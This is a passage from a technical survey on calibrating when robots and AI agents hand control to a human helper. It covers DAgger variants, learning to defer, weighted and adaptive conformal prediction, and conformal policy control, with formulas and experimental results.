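Later that year, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced hand-tuned thresholds with thresholds derived from a limit on how often the robot may ask for help. The supervisor sets this limit, α, as a share of time steps.

It uses two scores. *Novelty* is the variance of an ensemble of networks, as in EnsembleDAgger. *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with a slight discount for taking longer. Risk can be high in a familiar state, such as a narrow passage through which every demonstration goes. The rule has two parts:

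- while the robot has control, hand over if novelty > δ_H or risk > β_H;
- while the helper has control, return it if the actual disagreement < δ_R and risk < β_R.

According to the pseudocode, the first thresholds come from the supervisor's demonstrations. After every episode, the method resets δ_H and β_H to the (1 − α)-quantiles of novelty and risk over all states the robot has visited. If α = 1% and the robot has visited 5,000 states, β_H becomes the risk value that only 50 of them exceed. The threshold for returning control, β_R, is the median risk over the same states, while δ_R is the average disagreement in states the supervisor visited.

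This changed the calibration because the data now include states that the robot reached through its own actions. If the next episode resembles the earlier ones, each score will trigger a request at about 1% of steps. The data also include states that earlier, less capable versions of the robot reached, so they can be out of date for the current policy.

The main experiment was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a peg. All the interactive methods began with 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps with a person available to help. Afterwards, the researchers tested each trained robot for 100 episodes without help:

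| Training method | Successes without help | Human actions during the 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 996 |
| The person decides when to intervene | 57 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 4,153 |

Behavior cloning, trained on 45 demonstrations with no interventions, also succeeded 24 times. ThriftyDAgger succeeded only 49 times when either the novelty score or the risk score was removed. With the person available during testing, the full version of ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 episodes, compared with 17 for SafeDAgger and 11 for LazyDAgger.

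Novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, both close to the 1% target. But the budget limits only how often the robot asks for help, not how long the help lasts, and the person performed 42% of all training steps. ThriftyDAgger's robot therefore learned from 2.7 times as many human corrections as SafeDAgger's, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data rather than better-timed requests.

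A budget for requests also does not limit errors. If the robot's situation deteriorates and risk scores rise everywhere, the quantile rises too, and the robot keeps control at risk scores that would earlier have triggered a handover. The request rate stays near 1% whether the robot errs at 1% of steps or at 20%.

### ASkDAgger: adjusting the threshold from feedback

Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, make the same objection to a query rate that ignores performance. Their method is a current form of threshold adjustment that gets more information from each request. The robot shows the teacher the action it was planning, and the teacher marks it as valid or corrects it. Each request then yields an uncertainty score paired with a verdict.

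The user can set a target for *sensitivity*, the share of the robot's invalid plans that lead to a request. At each step, the method resets the threshold γ as follows:

1. Take the most recent steps, going back far enough to include a minimum number of known failures (15 in the robot simulations).
2. Uncertainty tends to drift as the robot learns. Fit a straight line to that drift and shift the older scores to the current level.
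3. From the steps with verdicts, fit a logistic curve that gives the probability of an invalid plan at each level of uncertainty.
4. For steps where the robot did not ask, draw an artificial verdict from this curve.
5. Find the γ that would have caught the desired share of failures. Repeat the draws several times and use the median.

Verdicts from uncertain steps alone would reveal little about confident mistakes, which was the gap in SafeDAgger's data. The robot therefore also asks at random, with probability p, even when its uncertainty is below γ. The random requests catch some failures too, so the threshold itself need only catch a share σ that satisfies

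target sensitivity = σ + p(1 − σ).

With a target of 90% and p = 20%, σ is 87.5%.

Sensitivity stayed near the 90% target during training in four simulated tasks of packing and sorting objects and in a real task of inserting bolts into a model engine. The most thorough test covered nine target values with ten repetitions each, but it used handwritten digits. The model kept changing as it learned, but its answers had no effect on which image came next, so the test did not include input shifts caused by the model's own actions. The evidence for the method is experimental, whereas ConformalDAgger, a related method, updates its threshold by a rule with a long-run coverage guarantee.

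The error rate among accepted actions can change even when sensitivity stays constant. Suppose the rule catches 90% of invalid plans. If half of all plans are invalid and the rule accepts 40% of them overall, then 12.5% of accepted actions are wrong. If 5% of plans are invalid and the rule accepts 80% overall, about 0.6% are wrong. Luijkx and colleagues offer another setting that targets a minimum success rate for the robot and teacher together, which is closer to what most users care about. All settings require a teacher who can judge a plan before the robot carries it out, so the method suits decisions such as which bolt to pick up but is impractical for steering many times per second.

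The methods use these states to set the threshold for asking:

| Method | Score that triggers a handover | States behind the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement with the expert | The expert's |
| EnsembleDAgger | Actual disagreement, or variance | None (fixed in advance), or a uniform grid |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement | The expert's, then tuning by hand on repeated runs |
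| ThriftyDAgger | Variance, or risk of failure | All those the robot has visited |
| ASkDAgger | Uncertainty about the planned action | Recent ones from the robot and teacher together |

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer: simulating the consequences

Collecting the robot's own states is not an option where trying out a policy could kill someone. For medical treatment, Joshi and colleagues instead learned a model of the patient's dynamics from logs of clinicians' decisions. The model gives the probability of each next state after each treatment, and software can use it to work out which states a mixture of algorithm and clinician would reach.

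Their method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, compares two options in state s at time t. Let V_act be the expected total reward if the algorithm acts now and the deferral rule decides at every later step. Let V_defer be the same quantity if the clinician acts now. With c for the cost of a deferral, the rule defers if

P(V_act < V_defer − c) > τ.

Both options include the same later deferrals, so the comparison is between deferring now and waiting at least one more step. The probability reflects uncertainty about the dynamics. The researchers drew 200 models that were plausible given the logs and counted the share in which deferring now was better by more than c. They computed the decisions backward from the last step, so that the later ones were already set at each earlier step.

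The first test was an artificial task with eight states and 15 steps. One state loses 5 points, the others earn 1 point each, and the algorithm makes mistakes in three harmless-looking states that lead toward the bad one. In a comparison with no penalty for deferring, the method deferred in those three states, before any harm, while a variant that used only the immediate reward deferred in the bad state, when it was too late. The second test used a diabetes simulator in which the patient's response to insulin changes over the day, and a learned program played the clinician. The table gives average total reward, with the share of deferred steps in parentheses.

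| | Eight-state task | Diabetes simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| Immediate reward only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) |
| Method of Mozannar and Sontag | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) |
| Method of Madras and colleagues | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) |
| Clinician alone | 5.5 | 34.2 |
| Algorithm alone | −1.8 | 13.2 |

Looking ahead made a large difference in the first task and almost none in the second, where the effects of a treatment appear quickly. The results reported for each method are its best after a search over its settings, which for Sequential Learning-to-Defer meant 66 combinations of c and τ. A hospital with only logs would have to use the learned model itself to choose the combination.

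The main weakness is that the model is least reliable where the logs contain little data. In the two-state example, 10,000 logged steps make up 200 tasks of 50 steps, with 200 off-track steps among them. Joshi and colleagues estimate the dynamics separately for each time step, to allow for change, which would leave about four off-track observations per time step, all showing the clinician's actions. There may be no observations for cases where the algorithm would act differently, and the decision to defer matters most in those cases.

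Drawing many plausible models offers some protection. If the data contain little information about a state, deferring may be better under about half of the models, so the agent defers at a threshold of 0.2 or 0.4, the values that worked best for the full method. This helps only if the range of models includes one close to the truth.

The results on records of HIV patients suggest that the protection matters. The method scored 14.8 with 200 models but 9.3 with one, while the clinicians' policy alone scored 14.1. Joshi and colleagues could not try the treatments on real patients, so they computed all three scores in a model estimated from the records. They acknowledge that an error in that model would bias the comparison.

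## Reweighting logged data to match the new policy (2019 to 2026)

Joshi and colleagues simulated patients to learn which states their deferral rule would lead to. Reweighting instead uses the logged cases and counts some more heavily than others. In the two-state example, each logged off-track case should count about 14 times, because off-track states are that much more common once the agent runs. Applying the weights is easy, but finding them is hard because they depend on which states the agent's own actions will lead to.

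### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to new cases whose inputs occur with different frequencies than the calibration inputs. The importance weight of an input x is

w(x) = (frequency of x among new cases) / (frequency of x among logged cases).

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives the n calibration cases and the new case equal shares of 1/(n + 1). The weighted version gives calibration case i the share

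pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new case's own share has w(x) in the numerator. To find the threshold q̂, sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the lowest score, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is q̂, and the prediction set follows from it as before.

The new case's score is unknown, so the method assumes the worst possible value and never counts the case's share toward the total. If the calibration shares add up to less than 1 − α, no finite threshold works and the set contains every possible answer. Under the rule of Ren and colleagues, the robot would then ask for help.

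The proof starts with all n + 1 cases shuffled together and the new one unmarked. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability of seeing these cases if case i is new is the product of three factors: the logged frequencies of all the inputs, the chances of the outcomes given the inputs, and w(xᵢ), which is included because case i came from the new distribution. Only w(xᵢ) depends on which case is new, so the other factors cancel and case i is the new one with probability pᵢ. The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

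This argument assumes that the shift is a covariate shift, that the weights are correct up to a constant factor (which cancels), that the new case is independent of the logged ones, and that every input the new policy can encounter had some chance of appearing in the logs. A running agent can violate each of the last three assumptions.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from airfoils, with a coverage target of 90%, and created a shift by resampling the test cases unevenly. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell new inputs from logged ones. If the classifier assigns probability p to an input being new, that input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Average coverage with the estimated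 weights was 91.0%. Training the classifier requires a sample of new inputs but not their outcomes. For an agent, this would mean collecting states from a trial run, but nobody would have to mark the actions as right or wrong.

Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without a shift, because a few heavy cases largely determined the threshold. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

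n̂ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size, n̂, equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one case has nearly all the weight. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only n̂ calibration cases, coverage varied about as much as it did with the weighted method.

The 1 − α guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that designers might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) looks for guarantees that hold with high probability for the one set they have, which requires a stricter target level. Bounds based on the largest weight can be very pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, the weight is about 21 in one group and 0.99 everywhere else. Such a bound in effect divides the size of the calibration set by about 21, although nearly all cases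 have a weight close to 1.

### Weights in the two-state example

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups whose frequencies change, which is also the structure of the two-state example. The weights there are

- off-track states: 28.6% / 2% = 14.3;
- routine states: 71.4% / 98% = 0.73.

Of 1,000 logged cases, 20 are off track and 980 are routine. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 4,602, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 4,602, or about 217.

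Counting each accepted action and error by its weight gives an accepted-error rate of 10.5%, the same rate the running agent produces. The logs contained barely enough information to expose the bad threshold. About 20 accepted off-track actions carry a third of the total weight, and each one that turns out wrong adds 1.7 percentage points to the estimate. Six of them were wrong. If chance had made it four, the estimate would have been about 7%, and with eight it would have been 14%.

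A smaller log would have made conformal prediction useless in off-track states. With 100 logged cases, a new off-track case would have 14.3 / 114.3 = 12.5% of the total weight. The logged cases would have the other 87.5%, which is less than the 90% needed at α = 10%, so the prediction set would contain every possible output.

These weights also depend on the threshold, so comparing several thresholds requires a separate set of weights for each. With a threshold that accepts only 50% of off-track actions, for example, the off-track weight would be 0.8 instead of 14.3.

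### Which part of the weight designers know

So far the weights have come from the example's known transition probabilities. In a real system, designers know the agent's policy but not how the world responds to it. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, separate the known part from the unknown part. Under the policy that produced the logs, the probability of meeting state s, taking action a and seeing outcome y is

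d_log(s) × π_log(a | s) × K(y | s, a).

Here d_log is the state distribution, π_log gives the probability of each action in a state, and K describes how the world responds. Under the new policy, the first two factors become d_new and π_new. K stays the same, provided the world itself has not changed. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels K:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_log(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s)].

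Designers can compute the second ratio, which compares the two policies, if both policies are programs that output the probabilities of their actions. If a person produced the logs, designers have to estimate π_log. The first ratio compares how often the two policies reach a state, which depends on everything that happened earlier in the task, so knowing both policies is not enough to compute it.

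A deferral threshold often depends only on the state ratio, which is the unknown part. In the two-state example, the designers tested the threshold by checking what the agent would propose in each logged state. The agent proposes the same actions in a given state whether or not it is in control, so the action ratio is 1. The whole correction, from 0.73 to 14.3, therefore comes from the state ratio.

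### Weights over a whole task

The unknown responses also cancel if one compares complete runs. The probability of a run is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the world's response. If both policies face the same first states and the same world, only the action probabilities differ. The weight of a run is therefore the product, over all its steps, of

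π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s).

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) uses this product to predict where several agents will go after one of them changes its policy. Designers can compute the product without a model of the environment, but multiplying many ratios makes the weights extremely uneven.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, state how fast this happens. If the one-step ratios are independent and follow the same distribution, the average squared weight of a run is the average squared ratio of one step raised to the power T. Suppose the logged policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy prefers one of them. If it chooses that action 60% of the time, the one-step ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared ratio is 1.04. At 70%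 it is 1.16. Dividing 1,000 logged runs by the average squared weight gives their approximate effective number:

| Steps in the task | New policy chooses 60/40 | New policy chooses 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 862 |
| 10 | 676 | 227 |
| 25 | 375 | 24 |
| 50 | 141 | 0.6 |

A value below 1 means that even 1,000 runs are too few for a usable estimate. A modest preference at each step makes the logs nearly useless for a 50-step task.

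Kuipers and colleagues simulated three agents that had to cover three landmarks. They biased one agent toward a fixed direction and predicted all positions 8 or 12 steps ahead with a target coverage of 95%. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage even at the smallest bias, 10%, and fell short by up to 20 percentage points across the experiments. Their weighted method kept its coverage up to a bias of 20% but then slipped below the target, because it searches for the largest relevant weight and sometimes misses it. At biases of 20% and above, about 5% to 7% of test cases received an unbounded prediction region. In a racing simulation, they predicted only four steps ahead and left out the results for the largest shifts, where the weights became extremely large and the guarantee became trivial. These simulations are better evidence for the present problem than the airfoil test, because an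 actual change of policy caused the shift. However, the logged policy took a random action 10% of the time, so every action had some chance of appearing in the data, which isn't assured in logs of a careful person.

If only long-run averages matter, the product is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues explain that the ratio of long-run frequencies is then enough, and that it does not grow with the horizon. The weights of 14.3 and 0.73 are ratios of this kind. They still have to be estimated, and the estimate depends on how well the logs cover the new policy's states and how quickly the starting point stops affecting the process. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which predicts a policy's total future reward, involves a related trade-off because its coverage falls short in proportion to errors in the weights, and weights that span many steps are hard to estimate.

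### States that never appear in the logs

If the new policy can reach a state that had no chance of appearing in the logs, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues distinguish this problem from having only a few relevant cases, where the estimate is noisy but more data will improve it. More data from the same source won't help if the state could never appear in it, and the most one can get is a range of possible answers. Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but doesn't supply the missing information.

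The failure can also go unnoticed. Suppose the operator in the two-state example never went off track. All 1,000 logged cases are then routine and have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, and the estimated accepted-error rate is 1%. Even someone who knew that the agent would spend 28.6% of its steps off track could conclude only that the true rate lies between 0.7% and 34%.

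In principle, weighted conformal prediction handles an unfamiliar state safely. The state gets an infinite weight, so the prediction set contains everything and the agent hands over. In practice, the weight is estimated and may well be finite. When Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests as the classifier, about 2% of the inputs got a probability of exactly 1 and hence an infinite weight. To avoid numerical problems, they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. That was harmless in their test because the shifted cases came from the same pool as the logs. For an agent in an unfamiliar state, the same limits could remove the infinite weight that would have triggered a handover.

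### When the data determine the next inputs

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new case is independent of the calibration data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied a setting where this is false. A protein engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to propose a brighter one. Different measurements would have led to a different model and a different proposal. Fannjiang and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift*. They give autonomous driving as another example, because a car's actions change the situations it encounters next.

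Their solution computes the weight for each calibration case i by swapping that case with the new one. It retrains the model with the new case in place of case i, then calculates how likely the engineer would have been to propose protein i based on that model. The resulting prediction sets reach the target coverage with any number of cases. With 384 training proteins and 111 candidate brightness values, the direct calculation would require training almost 43,000 models, but a shortcut for linear models reduces this to 385.

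The weights are exact in this setting because the engineer chooses the input directly. Fannjiang and colleagues used a formula they had chosen to sample designs, giving higher probability to those with higher predicted brightness. The process has no intermediate states or unknown responses, so the whole weight is a ratio of action probabilities. A language-model agent, by contrast, chooses its next command, but the simulator or website determines the state that follows.

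They also suggest training the model on one half of the data and calibrating on the other, which takes less computation. Once the model is fixed, new inputs no longer depend on the calibration half, and the ordinary weighted method applies. Splitting the data does not help as much with a deferral threshold, because the calibration half determines the threshold, which determines when the agent acts and therefore its later states.

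Prinster and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to any number of rounds and, in theory, to any joint distribution of the data. The pile argument requires only the relative probability of each possible order of the cases, so it still works without exchangeability, which makes all orders equally likely. But one must then add up the probabilities of all (n + 1)! orders, and know the distribution well enough to compute them. If the agent chooses its own inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, the unknown outcome probabilities cancel, leaving only the known probabilities of the agent's choices.

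With 32 starting cases and 10 later choices, the sum still has about 5 quadrillion terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore count only the most recent choices, and counting the last three leaves about 69,000 terms. The formal guarantee requires the exact weights, so only experiments support this shortcut. In ten rounds of simulated protein design, counting the last three or four choices kept coverage at the target, while unweighted and one-round methods fell below it. The method also maintained coverage over 70 rounds of choosing which cases to label. Some of the protein intervals were infinitely wide, but restricting how far the agent could move from its earlier choices made them finite.

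### Limiting how far the new policy may depart

In 2026, a team that again included Prinster and Stanton made this restriction the main idea of conformal policy control. They observe that earlier weighted methods describe the uncertainty of an already fixed policy. Using the output of those methods to choose a policy creates a new dependence on the data, which invalidates the guarantee. Conformal policy control includes the choice of policy in the calibration.

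It starts from a *safe policy*, π_safe, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and a new policy, π_new, that performs better but may be unsafe. A number β limits how much more likely an action may become:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(π_new(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x)).

The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose there are two actions, a cautious one that violates a safety constraint 1% of the time and a bold one that does so 30% of the time. The safe policy chooses the bold action 5% of the time and the new policy 80%. Different caps give these results:

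| β | Share of bold actions | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 6.8% |
| 1.8 | 31% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 15.5% |
| 16 or more | 80% | 24.2% |

A target of 10% would allow β = 1.8. The designers do not know the violation rates, so they estimate them from the safe policy's data:

1. Start with the smallest β, where the capped policy equals the safe one.
2. Weight each logged loss by how much more likely the capped policy is to take that action. Add the worst possible loss for the case still to come, multiplied by the largest weight it could have.
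3. If the total is at most α, raise β a little and repeat.
4. At the first β that fails, stop and use the previous one.

The search starts from the safe end and accepts a value of β only if all smaller values passed too. Estimated risk can rise and fall as β grows, so starting from the aggressive end and stopping at the first acceptable value could select a β that looks safe by luck. Choosing the loosest acceptable threshold has a similar problem.

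If losses lie between 0 and B, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the limit is 11.8%. As in the 2024 paper, the proof needs exact weights. The experiments used approximations, including a single mixture in place of all the past policies.

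Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on three tasks:

- *Medical questions.* A threshold decides which claims in a language model's answer to keep, and the loss is the share of kept claims that are false. This is an accepted-error rate. It stayed at or below every target tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The test used a related calibration method for thresholds, without a policy cap, on randomly split data.
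- *Choosing data to label.* On three data sets, the method held violations to a 20% target while the model's predictions improved. In some cases they improved more than without the cap.
- *Designing sequences.* A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, many of which broke the task's rules. Without a cap, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80%. Moderate caps gave slightly better designs than no cap, but only with tolerances above 60% invalid, which few would call safe outside a simulation.

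For a multi-step agent, the method's main limitation is that it assumes a stationary environment. It reweights only the actions and treats the frequencies of the situations x as fixed, so it corrects only the known part of the weight. Applied step by step to the two-state example, it would keep the operator's 2% share of off-track states and would not account for the cause of the failure.

Treating a whole task as one action would avoid this, but then the cap would be hard to enforce. To sample from the capped policy, the software draws an action from one of the two policies and sometimes rejects it. That works for a protein sequence, which can be discarded before anyone makes the protein, but not for a task whose fifty steps have taken effect. A person's decisions are also a poor choice of safe policy, because the method needs the probability of every logged action.

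### A robot test and the cost of wrong weights

Mittal and Gupta measured how far coverage can fall under a distribution shift when the predictor stays the same. They used a published *world model*, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a given action. Their data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 recorded episodes in which a real robot arm picked up, pushed or folded things. Because the model was less accurate for large movements, they favored small movements when drawing calibration cases and large ones when drawing test cases. They varied the strength of this bias, and at each strength they drew 500 calibration cases and aimed for 90% coverage.

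| Difference between calibration and test cases | Coverage without weights | With estimated weights | With weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The first column gives the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. The effective sample sizes are for the uncapped estimated weights. At the strongest shift, using the exact weights instead gave 91.0% coverage.

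Mittal and Gupta created this shift by resampling the 192 transitions, not by running an agent. Every test case therefore also had a chance of appearing in the calibration data, which ruled out missing states. The classifier that estimated the weights used the same measure of movement that had defined the shift, and its formula had the correct form. The results show that weighting works when its assumptions hold, but they give little evidence of how often an agent's own actions would satisfy those assumptions.

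Their bound on the cost of wrong weights is more broadly useful. Let Q be the distribution the agent will really face and Q̂ the one that the estimated weights imply. If the weights come from data separate from the calibration cases, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

where TV is the total variation distance. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 at the strongest shift, but it moved Q̂ 18.7 percentage points away from Q. The guarantee fell to 71.3%, and the actual coverage to 83.8%. In the two-state example, someone who estimated the off-track share at 20% instead of 28.6% would be wrong by 8.6 points, which lowers a 90% guarantee to 81.4%. With no weights at all, it would be 63.4%.

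The bound applies to one prediction at a time, not a whole task. Using it also requires a limit on the distance between Q and Q̂, and the limit that Mittal and Gupta derived from the classifier's error was loose. At the strongest shift, it guaranteed only 66.5% coverage, while actual coverage was 90.9%. To train such a classifier for a deployed agent, designers would need a sample of the states the agent meets, which they can collect only by running it.

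## Updating the threshold while the agent runs (2021 to 2026)

If running the agent is the only way to find out which states it will reach, designers can adjust the threshold during the run. They start from a reasonable value, loosen it slightly after each good step and tighten it sharply after each bad one. Prinster and colleagues describe such methods and reweighting as the two main approaches for agents that influence their own data. These methods don't need importance weights or a model of the environment, but they need timely information about the agent's errors, which is often hard to get when the agent acts without a helper.

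### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the basic method for prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction computes its threshold from a fixed miss rate α. Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, uses a working value αₜ instead and changes it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set at step t missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ can stay level only if one set in ten misses.

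The proof that the miss rate approaches α takes two steps. First, αₜ cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. Second, adding up all the updates gives

αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ × (αt − number of misses so far).

Since the left side stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the number of misses can never differ from αt by more than a fixed amount. Dividing by t gives

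|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γt).

In the example, if αₜ starts at 10%, this margin is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate each day, with a coverage target of 90%. Their main results show four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed α clearly failed on them. With ACI, coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. With a fixed α, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. The forecasts did not affect the market, so the test involved only exogenous shifts.

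### The conformal controller

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, applied the same kind of update directly to an agent's decisions. They use a number λ that makes the agent bolder as it increases, and a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 that measures how badly step t went. Their *conformal controller* sets

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size.

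In a deferral rule, λ can be the threshold, so the agent acts if its uncertainty is at most λₜ. Let the loss be 1 if the agent acts and makes an error, and 0 otherwise, including when it defers. With ε = 2% and η = 0.05, each such error lowers the threshold by 0.049, and every other step raises it by 0.001.

Adding up the updates over t steps and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁) / (ηt).

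This is an identity, true of any sequence of losses. It becomes a guarantee if something stops λ from falling indefinitely. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that there is a safe setting, λ_safe. If λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those K steps must be at most ε. Since λ moves by no more than η per step, it can fall at most Kη below λ_safe before it stops falling. Substituting this lowest value gives, for t ≥ K,

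average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

Suppose uncertainty lies between 0 and 1, and the agent starts by accepting everything, so λ₁ = 1. At λ = 0 it defers everything and cannot make an accepted error, so λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. The bound is then 2% + 21/t:

| Steps | Bound on the average | Accepted errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 41 |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 221 |

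The bound is nearly useless for a single 50-step task, but it becomes informative over 200 such tasks if the threshold carries over from one task to the next.

The update and its guarantee don't depend on what caused the losses. If the agent's mistakes lead it into harder states, the resulting errors are added to the sum like any others and lower the threshold. The guarantees in earlier sections compare the distribution of the logs with that of the running agent, but this one concerns only the sequence that occurred. It therefore holds even if the agent caused that sequence, as long as the safe setting works in every state the agent can reach.

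In the two-state example, accepted errors occur on about 9% of steps once the agent runs, so a controller with a 2% target would keep tightening the rule. If tightening affected only off-track states, the rule would end up accepting about 84% of off-track actions instead of 98%, and the agent would spend about 5% of its steps off track instead of 28.6%. The controller would not need information about which states are off track or how often they appear in the logs.

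The accepted-error rate would still be 2.5%, because the controller averages over all steps and the rule defers at about a fifth of them. Updating λ only when the agent acts would make the controller average over accepted actions instead. By the same arithmetic, the accepted-error rate would then be at most 2% + 21/n after n accepted actions. But if the threshold fell so low that the agent deferred everything, the updates would stop and the agent would defer forever.

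Sometimes errors are discovered only at the end of a task. The controller can then keep the threshold fixed during each task and update it afterwards, with a loss of 1 if the task contained any accepted error. After 1,000 tasks, at most 4.1% of them would have contained an accepted error. This guarantee is much stronger than the same limit applied to steps, and meeting it would usually take far more deferrals.

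### What a long-run average leaves out

The bound allows errors to come in bursts. After 5,000 steps without an accepted error, the threshold in the example has risen from 1 to 6, although any value above 1 already accepts everything. If the agent then became confidently wrong, it could make 123 accepted errors in a row before the threshold fell below 0. Capping λ at 1 would reduce this to 21 and leave the upper bound intact. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for prediction sets whose scores have a limited range. Their bound applies to any stretch of W steps, and with the numbers above the margin is again 21/W. That still permits 22 misses in a single 50-step task.

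Larger steps shorten the bursts. With η = 0.5, the margin falls from 21/t to 3/t, but a single accepted error moves the threshold by half its range. Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off for ACI and chose γ = 0.005 because it kept αₜ fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts they saw.

A useless rule can also meet the target average. Suppose a rule defers at 98% of steps and the agent is wrong every time it acts. Accepted errors then make up 2% of all steps, which is exactly the target. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee of utility, which for a deferral rule includes how much work the agent does itself. Meeting the average also doesn't limit the error rate in any particular kind of state. In the two-state example, 30% of accepted off-track actions are wrong both before and after the controller tightens the rule, because tightening changes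 only how often the agent acts when off track.

The assumption of a safe setting holds with K = 1 if the loss counts only accepted errors, because deferring prevents them immediately. The assumption is harder to meet if every off-track step adds 1 to the loss, whoever is in control, and the helper may need 10 steps to repair a mistake. The average loss over K steps of deferring is then guaranteed to be at most 2% only if K is at least 500. The bound becomes 2% + 520/t, which is 54% after 1,000 steps and 7.2% after 10,000. If some errors cannot be undone, no value of K satisfies the assumption.

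Lekeufack and colleagues define the condition over K steps because even a very cautious robot may be unable to change course in one step. They require it to hold for every possible sequence of inputs and outcomes, and say that establishing it takes knowledge of the domain. Prediction sets avoid this difficulty because a set that contains every answer never misses, whereas no physical action is safe in every situation.

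### Tests with robots and simulated cars

In their main experiment, Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area in a video of real pedestrians. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot's planner favored keeping away from people, with a target distance of 2 meters. At three of four step sizes, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, though it came within 1.1 meters of a pedestrian. At the smallest step size, the controller adapted too slowly and the robot hit someone.

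A planner that used ACI to draw prediction sets around pedestrians took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at each of three step sizes. Its sets grew after any wrong forecast, even for a person far away, and often left the robot with nowhere to go. Calibrating the decision directly avoids reacting to errors that don't matter. However, the test used only one video, and the recorded pedestrians could not respond to the robot, so its actions changed only its own position and therefore which people were nearby.

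Huang and colleagues tested a rule closer to deferral, with a cautious driving policy as the helper. A network forecasts a danger score based on how close the nearest car will be three steps later, and an online update similar to ACI maintains an error margin for this forecast. The car uses the cautious policy if the forecast plus the margin reaches a threshold, and a fast policy otherwise. The designers set the threshold by hand, and only the margin adapts.

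They trained both policies at 20 to 30 meters per second on a simulated highway with 50 other cars, then raised the speed limit. A drive ended at the first collision or after 40 seconds:

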